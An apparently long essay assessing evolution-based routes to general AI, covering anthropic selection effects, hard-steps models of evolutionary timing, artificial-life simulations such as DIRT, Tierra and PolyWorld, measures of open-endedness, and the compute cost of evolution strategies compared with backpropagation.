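Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", brains can improve by small steps from the simplest nervous systems to human level, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. In "Hard Intelligence", good designs are rare, no series of small improvements leads to them, and evolution finds one on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. In either scenario, every civilisation lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was, because observers can only find themselves where observers have come to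 exist. This bias is called an *observation selection effect*.

The figure of 1 in 10^1000 is deliberately extreme. The observable universe has very roughly 10^24 stars, so at those odds a region that size would almost certainly contain no intelligent life, and the scenario needs a universe that is vastly larger or infinite. But the evolutionary route to AI would fail even if the odds were much better. If one planet in a billion produced intelligence, a laboratory that repeated Earth's history once would almost certainly not produce it.

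### What follows from being here

Philosophers disagree about how much our existence should count as evidence. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your "reference class", which might be humans or all evolved intelligent beings. The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses under which many observers exist.

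Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and later learn that its number is 10 or lower.

| Rule | Probability of heads on waking | Probability of heads after seeing the number |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
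| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, waking up in a room is no evidence about the coin, because everyone wakes up in one whichever way it landed. The low number favours heads, because everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads but only 1 per cent do if it landed tails. Under SIA, tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads because it produces a hundred times as many people, and the low number then brings the odds back to even.

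The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose a million planets have life, and you think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on all of them or on just one. Learning that we evolved leaves the odds even under SSA, but under SIA it makes them a million to one in favour of intelligence evolving on all of them.

Someone who adopts SIA and starts out undecided between Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios should therefore end up favouring Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^1000 to one. Even biological evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. But SIA also implies that anyone who gave any chance beforehand to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us should now be certain that it does. SIA is a poor reason to fund a search because it overrides almost any observation.

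SSA has its own problem, since there is no agreed way to choose the reference class. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a rule that multiplies two probabilities: that someone with exactly your memories exists, and that you are that person rather than another observer. A larger population raises the first probability and lowers the second, so its size cancels out. They argue that the choice of reference class then makes no real difference, provided the class is large enough. Applying the rule, they find that the early appearance of life on Earth does not rule out life being rare.

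A different objection is that the selection effect rests on a mistake about evidence. Brandon Carter, the physicist who set out the argument in 1983, held that the probability of finding life on our own planet is 1 whether life starts easily or not, so by Bayes' theorem finding it leaves the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged. Whitmire's *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) replies that this is the "problem of old evidence", because a fact we already know has probability 1 on every hypothesis and so, by this reasoning, could never support any of them. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes the remedy as assessing the evidence from a time before life began, when Earth was like any other lifeless Earth-like planet and therefore a fair sample of them.

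The evolution of intelligence on Earth isn't convincing evidence that evolution usually produces intelligence, because nobody picked Earth before the outcome was known. A winning lottery ticket is like any other before the draw, and its win doesn't show that most tickets win.

Without SIA or Whitmire's remedy, the evidence has to come from things that observers would not necessarily find. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which human intelligence did not need. If you initially think it equally likely that 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets like ours have echolocation, finding it here makes the higher figure a hundred times as likely as the lower one.

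### Intelligence outside the human line

Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and some use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and may be comparable to the great apes.

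This is good evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to memory, flexible learning and tool use did not take extraordinary luck, but Shulman and Bostrom describe its limits. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons may have been hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage. For example, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins already present in a shared ancestor. And it might be that no amount of further evolution could turn an octopus brain into something like ours, much as a chess program is no starting point for a general intelligence.

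No other species has reached human-level intelligence. This may be because the last stage of evolving it is hard, or because the first species to reach it prevents others from doing so. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among our relatives before our species took over the niche and drove the rest to extinction.

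They also doubt that every event that looks unique happened only once. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired photosynthesis by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them.

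### What the dates show

Intelligent life took over four billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about another billion. Carter thought it odd that intelligence took nearly as long to evolve as Earth will be habitable in total, since the evolution of brains and the ageing of stars have little to do with each other. If evolution usually produced intelligence much faster than this, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so most planets never produce intelligence, and the few lucky ones, including Earth, tend to produce it late.

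The model behind this conclusion uses *hard steps*, necessary events whose average waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period, L. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n, so most successes come near the end of that period, with an average of L/(n + 1) left over. Carter at first believed that Earth had about five billion habitable years left, which allowed only one or two hard steps. With about one billion left out of 5.5 billion, the formula gives four or five, and Carter's later *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) includes a version with six, from the origin of life to large human brains.

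The dates limit how many hard steps there could have been, but they are almost no evidence of how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes a hundredth of an hour on average, and the hardest takes a hundred hours. Hardly anyone succeeds, but those who do spend about the same time, on average, on each of the three hardest locks, even though one of them is a hundred times harder than another. These times would hardly change if the hardest lock took a million years on average.

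Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, put these ideas into a Bayesian calculation. They took the dates of up to four transitions: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. Each has an unknown average waiting time, and before looking at the dates they gave every order of magnitude equal weight, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^19 years. They then corrected for the fact that we could only observe a history in which every transition finished in time. The results for a version without sexual reproduction are:

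| Chance of intelligence evolving while Earth is habitable | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.2% |
| Better than 1 in 10^12 | 51% | 6% |
| Better than 1 in 10^24 | 84% | 30% |

The dates count heavily against very fast transitions but not against extremely slow ones, so they shift probability towards slow ones. The size of the shift depends on the longest average wait considered possible. If that limit were about six billion years, there would be a 50% probability that intelligence had a better than 1 in 10 chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a limit is unrealistically low, since a transition that needs a particular combination of many rare changes could take almost any length of time. This is a reasonable opinion about biology, but the dates can't confirm it. Adopting SIA would also reverse the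 result.

Mills and colleagues explain the dates without hard steps. People can live permanently only where oxygen is at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9 per cent of Earth's history. Animals and cells with nuclei also had to wait for oxygen, though they needed much less. We may have arrived late because the air was unbreathable until late. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had earlier added an oxygen delay to their model and still found a probability of over 60 per cent that intelligence had less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of evolving. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved hard steps. Their account also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely, which astronomers might be able to test by looking for oxygen on other planets.

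Much of this dispute does not matter for AI, because engineers do not have to repeat the origin of life, the evolution of the cell nucleus or the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere. Intelligent life could be extremely rare even if the evolution that followed the first nervous systems was fairly easy. Octopuses and crows, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours, are some evidence that most of that later evolution was fairly easy.

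### Adding luck to the bill

If Earth was lucky, the evolution anchor is too low. Ahuja and Schmidt report Ege Erdil's attempt to calculate by how much, using Hanson's model of how alien civilisations arise and spread. In that model's middle case, one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that expands into space. Simulating 10^20 Earths would add twenty orders of magnitude to the compute required, but running one Earth for longer is far more efficient. With six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance of success by 2^6, or 64. Raising the chance by a factor of 10^20 therefore takes roughly 10^(20/6), or about 2,000, times as long. With three steps, the low end of Hanson's range, it takes about five million times as long, and with twelve it takes fewer than fifty. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor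 to at most 10^47 FLOP.

Erdil also argued that a correction might be unnecessary. Hard steps should be about 300 million years apart on average, so if all the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared in the last ten million years, that period seems too short to include a hard step.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a hard step in the model is a sudden event after a long wait, and the wait could have begun long before there were apes. Shulman and Bostrom conclude more cautiously from the same model that at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six million years ago, though even one could be enough to ruin the search.

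Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that the genetic code and symbolic language are the two evolutionary transitions that are hard by their nature. Each needs a code and an interpreter, which are of little use without each other, and the code has to help produce its own interpreter. They use game theory to support their conjecture that only a narrow set of evolutionary paths leads through such a transition. If they are right, the starting point of a search matters a great deal, because a population of simulated animals would have to invent a language, whereas a program trained on human writing has one from the start.

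### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, asks a similar question about training. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle tasks very different from those it trained on, as people do mathematics without having evolved for it. The "easy paths hypothesis" is that many environments would lead a large enough network to general intelligence by steady improvement. The "hard paths hypothesis" is that such environments are rare, and that in most environments training gets stuck on narrow skills that work well enough.

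Ngo takes hard paths seriously because researchers have so often been wrong about what a task requires. People once expected that an excellent chess program would have to be generally intelligent, but chess, Go and StarCraft turned out to have narrow solutions. Our ancestors' environment did lead to general intelligence, but we would observe this no matter how rare such environments are. That environment also had many features that may have mattered, including large social groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching and dexterous fingers, and nobody knows which a simulation could leave out.

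Ngo proposes a thought experiment in which an animal species is given brains with as many neurons as ours, but with no extra weight and no need for energy. The animals' bodies stay the same, and only their brains evolve for a hundred million years without human interference. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it. Ngo expects that most would not reach advanced mathematics or scientific laws, because they live alone, can't handle complex tools, or would soon dominate their surroundings so completely that more intelligence would bring no benefit.

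The experiment helps separate the drawbacks of having a brain from the benefits of using it, but its result is only Ngo's guess. He also points out that it doesn't entirely avoid the selection effect. Other animals share much of our history, including sexual selection. If sexual selection turns out to be essential, even success in many species would not show that an artificial world without it would work.

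One reader replied that environments were not what was holding AI back. The reader said that the lack of a good simulator had never been the obstacle to solving Go, that agents still struggled with some of the standard Atari games, and that OpenAI's GPT-3 language model had been trained on less than one full pass through its text data. Ngo agreed that the case was much weaker for the present and said that his main concern was the coming decades. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

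That future has more or less arrived in terms of computing power. GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train, and the largest runs today probably take around 10,000 times as much. Developers knew how to use the extra computing power, training models on more human text and then with reinforcement learning. The resulting models can reason, an ability Ngo had doubted text prediction alone would produce. He had already said in 2020 that GPT-3 made him think the environment mattered less than he had supposed.

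So human text was an easier path than he expected, but this helps little in judging worlds that contain no human data. DeepMind's AdA agent levelled off after about a month in its invented tasks, which is some evidence that the paths in such worlds are hard, though a larger network might have gone further.

### Engineers in place of evolution

Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, doubts that anyone will need to repeat the evolutionary search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares the human genome to the code that programmers write for training an AI. Learning during a person's life corresponds to running that code, and an adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained network. In this comparison, programmers take evolution's place by writing the code, so no separate search for a learning algorithm is needed.

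Byrnes gives two historical reasons to expect this. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not use an evolutionary search to design their aeroplanes. And people, not automated searches, invented the well-known learning algorithms. Byrnes thinks this is because automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for anyone to write, such as a network that recognises trucks in photographs. Testing a learning algorithm can take a supercomputer weeks, but the principles behind it are fairly simple. He does expect searches to adjust a few settings within designs that people understand.

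This is nearly the reverse of Clune's prediction that learned learning algorithms will overtake hand-designed ones. The historical record has become less one-sided since Byrnes wrote, because researchers have begun to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms. His point about the computation required still holds, since a search over learning algorithms must run a whole course of learning to test each candidate.

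If Byrnes is right, the better biological comparison is with the computation one brain performs while growing up. At Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, that is about 10^24 FLOP over 32 years (her forecast used a higher median, 10^28 FLOP, for training an AI on this basis). The 10^24 figure is seventeen orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, but training an AI with that little computation would require people to write a learning algorithm as good as the one evolution found.

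## Simulated ecologies in which agents only have to survive

Byrnes expects programmers to do the job that evolution did. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software, keep evolution but don't score the agents. Agents that gather enough food have offspring, and the rest die. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes the most literal recent test of this approach, by Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute. In their largest worlds, more than 60,000 agents lived at once on a grid of over a million squares. Each agent had its own neural network, and the networks changed only by mutation.

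### Food, water and no reward

In *DIRT*, Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues describe the simulator behind these experiments. Agents need energy and water to move and stay alive, and their bodies consist of a third resource, biomass. The world's total biomass never changes. Agents gain biomass by eating it from the ground, a parent must give each child a fixed amount, and agents that die leave theirs on the ground where they died. Biomass on the ground also produces energy by photosynthesis.

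Each agent's network has about 22,500 weights and chooses among actions such as moving and eating. The simplest agents sense only the resources on their own square. Some also have a compass, and others see the 7×7 block of squares around them. A child inherits its parent's weights with small random changes (noise with a scale of 0.03), and these weights don't change during its life. In the team's tests, populations tended to die out if the noise was ten times smaller or larger.

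A run of two million steps in the largest world took about ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or about fourteen hours when agents could see and fight.

### Fetching food from dry land

In the world called Beach, food lies both in the water and on land, but agents that stay on land die of thirst. In one run on a 256×256 grid, where agents had no compass, those in the water multiplied, and some strayed onto land, could not find their way back and died there. Each of these deaths moved biomass from the water to the land. By step 125,000 almost all of it was on land, and the last agent died around step 185,000, with plenty of food just out of reach.

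A run with a compass began similarly. Around step 150,000, however, some agents started walking inland, eating, and returning to the water, a behavior the team calls mining. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population lasted the full two million steps.

The team counted a run as a success if the food on land fell at least 10 per cent from its peak. They did four runs for each combination of world size and sensors:

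| Grid | Starting agents | Mined, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mined, without | Died out, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128×128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256×256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512×512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1024×1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

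Four runs are few, so the team also compared 192 runs on the 128×128 and 512×512 grids. Populations discovered mining at about six times the rate in the larger world, which had sixteen times the area. The compass, a sensor that the designers chose to provide, raised the rate about 35-fold.

The skill is also quite simple. On an island or an isthmus, an agent that walks straight east or west always reaches water again, and all four populations with a compass learned to mine there. No such rule works around a lake, where two of the four populations died out.

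### Sight and predation

In a second world, called Ocean, the agents could also attack one another. Sighted agents moved less and ate more often than blind ones. On the largest grid, sighted populations averaged about 63,000 agents and made up 37 per cent of the world's biomass, compared with about 23,000 agents and 15 per cent for blind populations.

The advantage of sight grew with the size of the world, from 1.3 times as many agents on the 128×128 grid to 2.8 times as many on the largest. It grew because blind agents foraged worse in larger worlds. Their share of the biomass fell from 35 to 15 per cent, while the sighted agents' share fell only slightly, from 41 to 37. Blind agents tended to gather in the corners, which probably served them worse in a larger world because the corners were a smaller part of it.

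Sight also made predators more accurate. On the largest grid, sighted agents attacked on 1.5 per cent of their steps and killed with 73 per cent of their attacks. Blind agents attacked four times as often but killed with only 24 per cent. In smaller worlds, blind agents sometimes killed just as reliably, perhaps because they were so crowded that almost any attack would hit another agent.

Designers still influence what evolves after they remove the score, because the rules of the simulation affect which behaviors help agents survive. When the team halved the damage an attack did, agents attacked less and spent more time foraging, even though the team had not changed any reward.

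### How small the experiment is

The neural computation in the largest runs is at most about 6×10^15 FLOP, since 60,000 agents acting for two million steps make 1.2×10^11 decisions, each taking about 50,000 FLOP. This is about 25 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, Cotra's estimate, in which the nematodes alone do that much computation in less than a billionth of a second.

An H100 could in principle do 6×10^15 operations in about six seconds, but these runs used one for ten hours or more. Most of its capacity went on simulating the world, moving data and recording results, or went unused. At the same efficiency, 100,000 chips running for a year would do less than 4×10^23 FLOP of neural computation, more than seventeen orders of magnitude below the anchor.

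A search this small should not be expected to produce agents as capable as an octopus, so the modest results are not evidence against the proposal. They are also only weak evidence for it, since agents that can fetch food from a beach are far from general intelligence. The trend with scale is more informative, because the same behaviour went from unreliable to dependable as the grid's area grew 256-fold from the smallest size to the largest. Without a compass, mining stayed rare on the beach at every grid size.

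The team checked whether a large world behaves like many small ones averaged together. They divided the same total area and number of starting agents into four, sixteen or sixty-four separate worlds. Among agents with a compass, mining appeared in all four of the large worlds and fifteen of the sixteen medium ones, but it was unreliable in the small ones, many of which died out. One likely reason is that agents in a large world can repopulate an area where all the others have died, and a useful mutation can spread. Walsman told John that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out early and has more time to recover.

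Larger networks also seemed to need larger worlds. With three-layer networks of about 78,000 weights, half the populations on the 256×256 grid died out, while those on the 512×512 grid consistently survived and mined. If that pattern holds, evolving more capable agents will take more computation, both because each agent will need more and because the search will need more agents.

### Tierra, Avida and PolyWorld

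People have been building worlds like this since the early 1990s. The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, in which the organisms are short computer programs that compete for memory and processor time. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes runs that each started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Tierra introduced random errors, and when the memory was nearly full it killed programs, mostly old or faulty ones.

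Parasites soon appeared, followed by other adaptations, none of which Ray had designed. A single mutation could make a program treat its middle as its end, so that it copied only its first 45 instructions into its offspring. The offspring had no copying code, but it could run a neighbour's. Other programs then evolved resistance, and new parasites overcame it. Next came "hyper-parasites", which took over a parasite's processor when it ran their code and made it copy them instead. After the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, programs evolved that could reproduce only beside others of their kind, followed by cheats of 27 instructions that exploited them.

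PolyWorld, from 1994, is closer to the Harvard experiment. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes simulated organisms that each had a brain of up to about 200 neurons. The brain learned during the organism's life and received a picture of the world from the organism's viewpoint. Large runs had about 300 organisms and took 13 seconds per step. Some organisms evolved to slow down at food, to flee or fight back when attacked, or to follow others.

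The Harvard simulator handles roughly 100,000 times as many agents per second as Yaeger's did thirty years earlier, but its agents behave in much the same ways. The newer evidence is far better, because the Harvard team compared many runs with controls, while Yaeger saw some of these behaviours in only one simulation.

PolyWorld initially used a makeshift fitness function that rewarded organisms for eating, mating and even just moving, and relied on survival alone only once a population could sustain itself. Survival also proved as easy to exploit as any other score. In early versions, parents did not have to give their offspring any energy, so each birth created energy from nothing. Colonies of "indolent cannibals" evolved that stayed in one place, mating, killing and eating one another. When Yaeger required parents to give some of their own energy to their offspring, such colonies appeared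 only occasionally.

Avida, another world of self-copying programs, rewards them for carrying out logical or arithmetical operations, so it restores some of the scoring that Tierra left out. A typical Avida population has about 10,000 programs, while each flask in a well-known laboratory experiment on bacterial evolution has an effective population of 30 million. Avida's generations are so much shorter that both produce a similar number of offspring per day, but rare innovations may depend on a large population, which shorter generations can't make up for.

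### Whether novelty continues

Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended, but later researchers disagreed. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* notes that most of a run's diversity appears near its start. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* gives the usual explanation, which is that the programs in both Tierra and Avida adapt quickly to a fairly simple environment and then have nothing left to exploit. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* reports that critics blame the environment for being too small and uniform.

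To settle such disputes, researchers need a way to measure open-endedness. *TerraLingua*, a 2026 study of ecologies of language-model agents, gives a common definition, in which an open-ended system keeps producing new and increasingly complex outcomes without settling into equilibrium. Hughes and colleagues judge novelty by an observer's prediction errors, but a well-known older method measures what survives. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes the version that Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed. They add up how much each species persists and spreads over its lifetime, subtract what would happen without adaptation, and average the result over all species. They also measure how much new adaptive activity keeps appearing. The fossil record of the last half-billion years falls clearly into their top class, in which innovation continues without limit, but Tierra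 does not.

Other measures use compression, because complex patterns are hard to compress. But random noise is even harder to compress, so it would score higher than any organism on compressibility alone. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, avoid this by comparing how random the individual symbols look with how far a compressor can shrink the whole population's code. The difference is large only if the code contains repeated structure.

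Rising scores can also give a false impression of steady improvement. In *DARLEI*, Nair, Shafiee and Wong (2023) evolved the bodies of simulated walkers using an explicit reward. In most of the experiments, descendants scored worse on average than their own ancestors. Walkers with more mutations in their ancestry still scored higher, because the best early walkers had more descendants, which accumulated more mutations. By the end, every surviving walker descended from just two of the original ones.

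No single measure can probably show whether a simulated ecology is open-ended. *Open-Ended Evolution*, an account of a 2015 workshop in York, reports agreement that there is more than one interesting kind of open-endedness. It also separates the signs that a system is open-ended from theories about what makes it so. Stepney (2021), in *Modelling and measuring open-endedness*, called open-ended systems a "major and as yet unachieved goal" of artificial life. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity.

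### Two experiments from 2026

Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, tested whether evolution can continue without a fitness function. A run counted as active if, by the median measurement, at least a tenth of genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations. Seven of twelve runs, each with a population of 512 over 10,000 generations, met this standard, but complexity levelled off within the same narrow range in all seven. The activity also depended on the software, which adjusted the harshness of the world to keep most agents alive and brought back old genotypes when variety fell. Without either mechanism, over 90 per cent of runs failed.

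Sharma then let agents alter their surroundings by releasing a lasting chemical. In a control group, agents incurred the penalty for releasing the chemical, but no chemical appeared. After 50,000 generations, complexity was the same in both groups. This is evidence against the idea that letting inhabitants change their world is enough to make it open-ended, though the populations were small and the agents may have been unable to use the chemical.

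Jha and colleagues returned to worlds made of programs. They started with 16,384 strings of 32 random bytes and paired them repeatedly, and self-copying programs emerged without a hand-written ancestor. Every instruction used energy, and a program could steal energy from its partner but lost a fifth of what it took. Stealing gained a program more energy in any single encounter, yet it remained rare. Each theft reduced the pair's total energy, so two programs that stole from each other both ended up with less than two that didn't. A program that stole too much could also run the pair out of energy before it had finished copying itself.

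Clune worries that worlds where agents compete to survive will breed violent or deceptive ones. Whether they do depends on the physics of the world, and in Jha and colleagues' simulation the physics made theft wasteful. The researchers are careful about the word "cooperative", since even the programs that never steal reproduce by overwriting their partners.

### Limits set by the agents' design

Evolution in their present world could not give the Harvard agents some of the abilities they lack. They have no memory, so they cannot remember where they found food. They cannot learn during their lives, and mutation changes the weights of their networks but not the wiring. They can take few actions and have nothing to build with. Better senses help such agents only up to a point. A 9×9 field of view was no better than a 7×7 one, probably because an agent with no memory can do little with a glimpse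 of distant food.

The simulator already supports smells, sounds, weather and seasons, and the team is working on running one world across many chips. If Ngo's hard paths hypothesis is right, a larger version of the same beach would produce steadier foragers but not cleverer ones. Walsman wants to know what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus or bird, and whether that needs an enormous world or only a small, well-designed one. He told John that the project is not meant to offer a new way of engineering AI in the near term.

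The agents' skills are also of little use elsewhere. An agent that has evolved to walk inland, eat and walk back has adapted to one arrangement of food and water, and it cannot learn another during its life. If the shoreline moved, its descendants would have to evolve the skill again.

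## Populations of a million against training by gradients

Only random mutation and survival shaped the Harvard agents' networks. Evolution strategies (ES) get more out of random changes by scoring many altered copies of one network and combining all the scores into a single update of the original. Researchers have recently run ES with populations of a million, and have used it on language models with billions of weights. Researchers usually train such networks with backpropagation, which calculates the gradient directly and needs no population.

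### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let θ stand for the network's d weights and f(θ) for its score. One update works like this:

1. Draw N random vectors ε₁ to ε_N, each with one number per weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Score the N variants θ + σε_i, where σ is a small number that sets the size of the changes.
3. Average the random vectors, weighting each by its variant's score: ĝ = (1/Nσ) × Σ f(θ + σε_i) ε_i.
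4. Change the weights to θ + αĝ, where α is the step size, and start again.

Researchers usually subtract the average score first, so the update moves towards variants that did better than average and away from those that did worse.

To see why this estimates the gradient, call the true gradient g. If σ is small, the score of a variant is close to f(θ) + σ(g·ε_i). Multiplying by ε_i and averaging removes the f(θ) term, because the random vectors point equally often in opposite directions. This leaves the average of (g·ε_i)ε_i, which approaches g as the number of variants grows. For example, if raising the seventeenth weight improves the score, variants in which that weight went up will score slightly better on average, so the weighted sum will raise it.

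Each variant changes all d weights at once, which makes the estimate of the gradient g noisy. The random vector ε_i for variant i has a length of about √d, and g·ε_i is typically about as large as the length of g. Each variant therefore contributes a vector, (g·ε_i)ε_i, that is about √d times as long as the gradient and points almost entirely in directions unrelated to it. Averaging over N variants reduces the random part by a factor of √N, which leaves a relative error of about √(d/N).

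With a billion weights and a million variants, the noise in the gradient estimate is √1000, or about 32, times as long as the gradient itself. Reducing the noise to 10 per cent of the gradient's length would take a hundred billion variants. Training can still make progress with the noisier estimate if the steps are small, because the noise changes direction at every update while the gradient's direction stays roughly the same.

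Backpropagation avoids the sampling. It runs the network once, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. This takes about three times as much computation as running the network alone, however many weights there are. With the computation needed to score three variants, which would yield only three numbers, backpropagation produces a correction to each of the billion weights.

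In the simple case where the score curves equally in every direction, the noise reduces the best step size by a factor of 1 + d/N. ES therefore needs about a thousand times as many updates as exact gradients would, and each update scores a million variants, so it uses about 300 million times as much computation as backpropagation. As long as N is well below d, halving the population doubles the number of updates, so a bigger population saves time but not computation.

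This estimate is too pessimistic for real networks. Random movement in a direction that doesn't affect the score does no harm, so the d in the formula should be the number of directions that do affect it. If only 10,000 of the billion do, a million variants give a relative error of about 0.1. ES also climbs a smoothed version of the score, averaged over the random changes, which helps when the score moves in jumps. For example, a tiny change to a network usually leaves its number of correct answers the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, but the average over many variants still rises in the direction of better networks.

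*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow, the expected update converges on the ordinary gradient. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can diverge even for smooth, well-behaved scores. The theorem describes the average over infinitely many variants, so a finite population still has the √(d/N) error. It implies that ES on a very large network is mostly a noisy way of computing what backpropagation computes exactly. Each update also reduces the whole population to a single network, so ES has nothing like Tierra's parasites or the spread of a mutation across a beach.

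### How much a generation can learn

Biologists have also asked how many bits of information natural selection can add to a species' genome per generation. MacKay (2002), in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, answers this for a simple model. Each genome has G bits, each bit is good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives.

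If mutation is the only source of variation, the whole population gains up to roughly one bit per generation. Once more than half the bits are good, a random flip is more likely to harm than help, so the mutation rate has to be low and the children differ little from one another. With sexual reproduction, a child takes each bit at random from one of two parents. The children are on average as fit as their parents, but their fitness varies by about √G, so selection gains on the order of √G bits per generation.

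For a genome of 1,000 bits that starts with half its bits correct, MacKay's formulas give about 80 generations to reach near perfection with sex and about 2,000 without. For a genome of 100 million bits, they give about 25,000 generations with sex and about 200 million without.

The benefit of a larger population grows more slowly than its size. Choosing which half of 2N children survive can convey at most 2N bits, but MacKay points out that much of this information is redundant. With twice as many animals, selection would mostly correct the same defects twice as often.

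Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. The information gained per generation can't exceed the population size, N, multiplied by a measure of how unevenly its members reproduce (doubled if selection acts on both parents). Older limits were much stricter because they assumed strong selection, which is inefficient. Making a rare gene take over in a single generation requires letting only its carriers breed, which gains just one bit per unit of unevenness, while gentle selection over many generations can gain up to N bits per unit. Hledík and colleagues also note that when breeders and genetic algorithms select too hard, the population responds faster at first but less in the long run, because it loses diversity.

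These results favour methods that use all the scores over methods that keep only a few winners. In the largest experiment by Sarkar and colleagues, the variants came in mirrored pairs, θ + σε and θ − σε, and the only information kept from each pair was which variant did better, or that they tied. With 1,048,576 variants, that is at most about 830,000 bits per update. Picking the best of a billion candidates gives about thirty bits, some of which reflect luck if the scores are noisy. In effect, ES makes every variant a parent of the next network, which extends MacKay's argument for sex well beyond two parents.

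The comparison is limited because each bit in MacKay's model helps or hurts independently of the rest, whereas the weights of a neural network interact. Crossing two separately trained networks usually produces a bad one, because the same weight may have a different function in each. ES avoids this problem because its variants are all small changes to the same network.

### Making a million variants affordable

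In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived evolution strategies (ES) for training agents to play games and control simulated robots, using at most 1,440 variants at a time. At about the same time, Felipe Such and colleagues evolved networks with millions of weights using a simple genetic algorithm. Much larger populations were impractical because every variant needed its own copy of every weight.

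The obstacle was moving data, not arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. In ordinary use, it fetches a weight once and applies it to hundreds of inputs. If every input goes to a different variant, the chip uses each fetched weight only once, does less than one operation per byte, and is idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

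The method that Sarkar and colleagues devised, called EGGROLL, makes the random changes in a form that the chip can handle cheaply. For each matrix of weights M, with m rows and n columns, it works as follows:

1. Draw two random vectors for each variant, A with m entries and B with n.
2. Multiply every entry of A by every entry of B to get a full matrix of changes, E = ABᵀ. All the weights change, but m + n numbers are enough to describe the changes. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, that is 16,384 numbers instead of 67 million.
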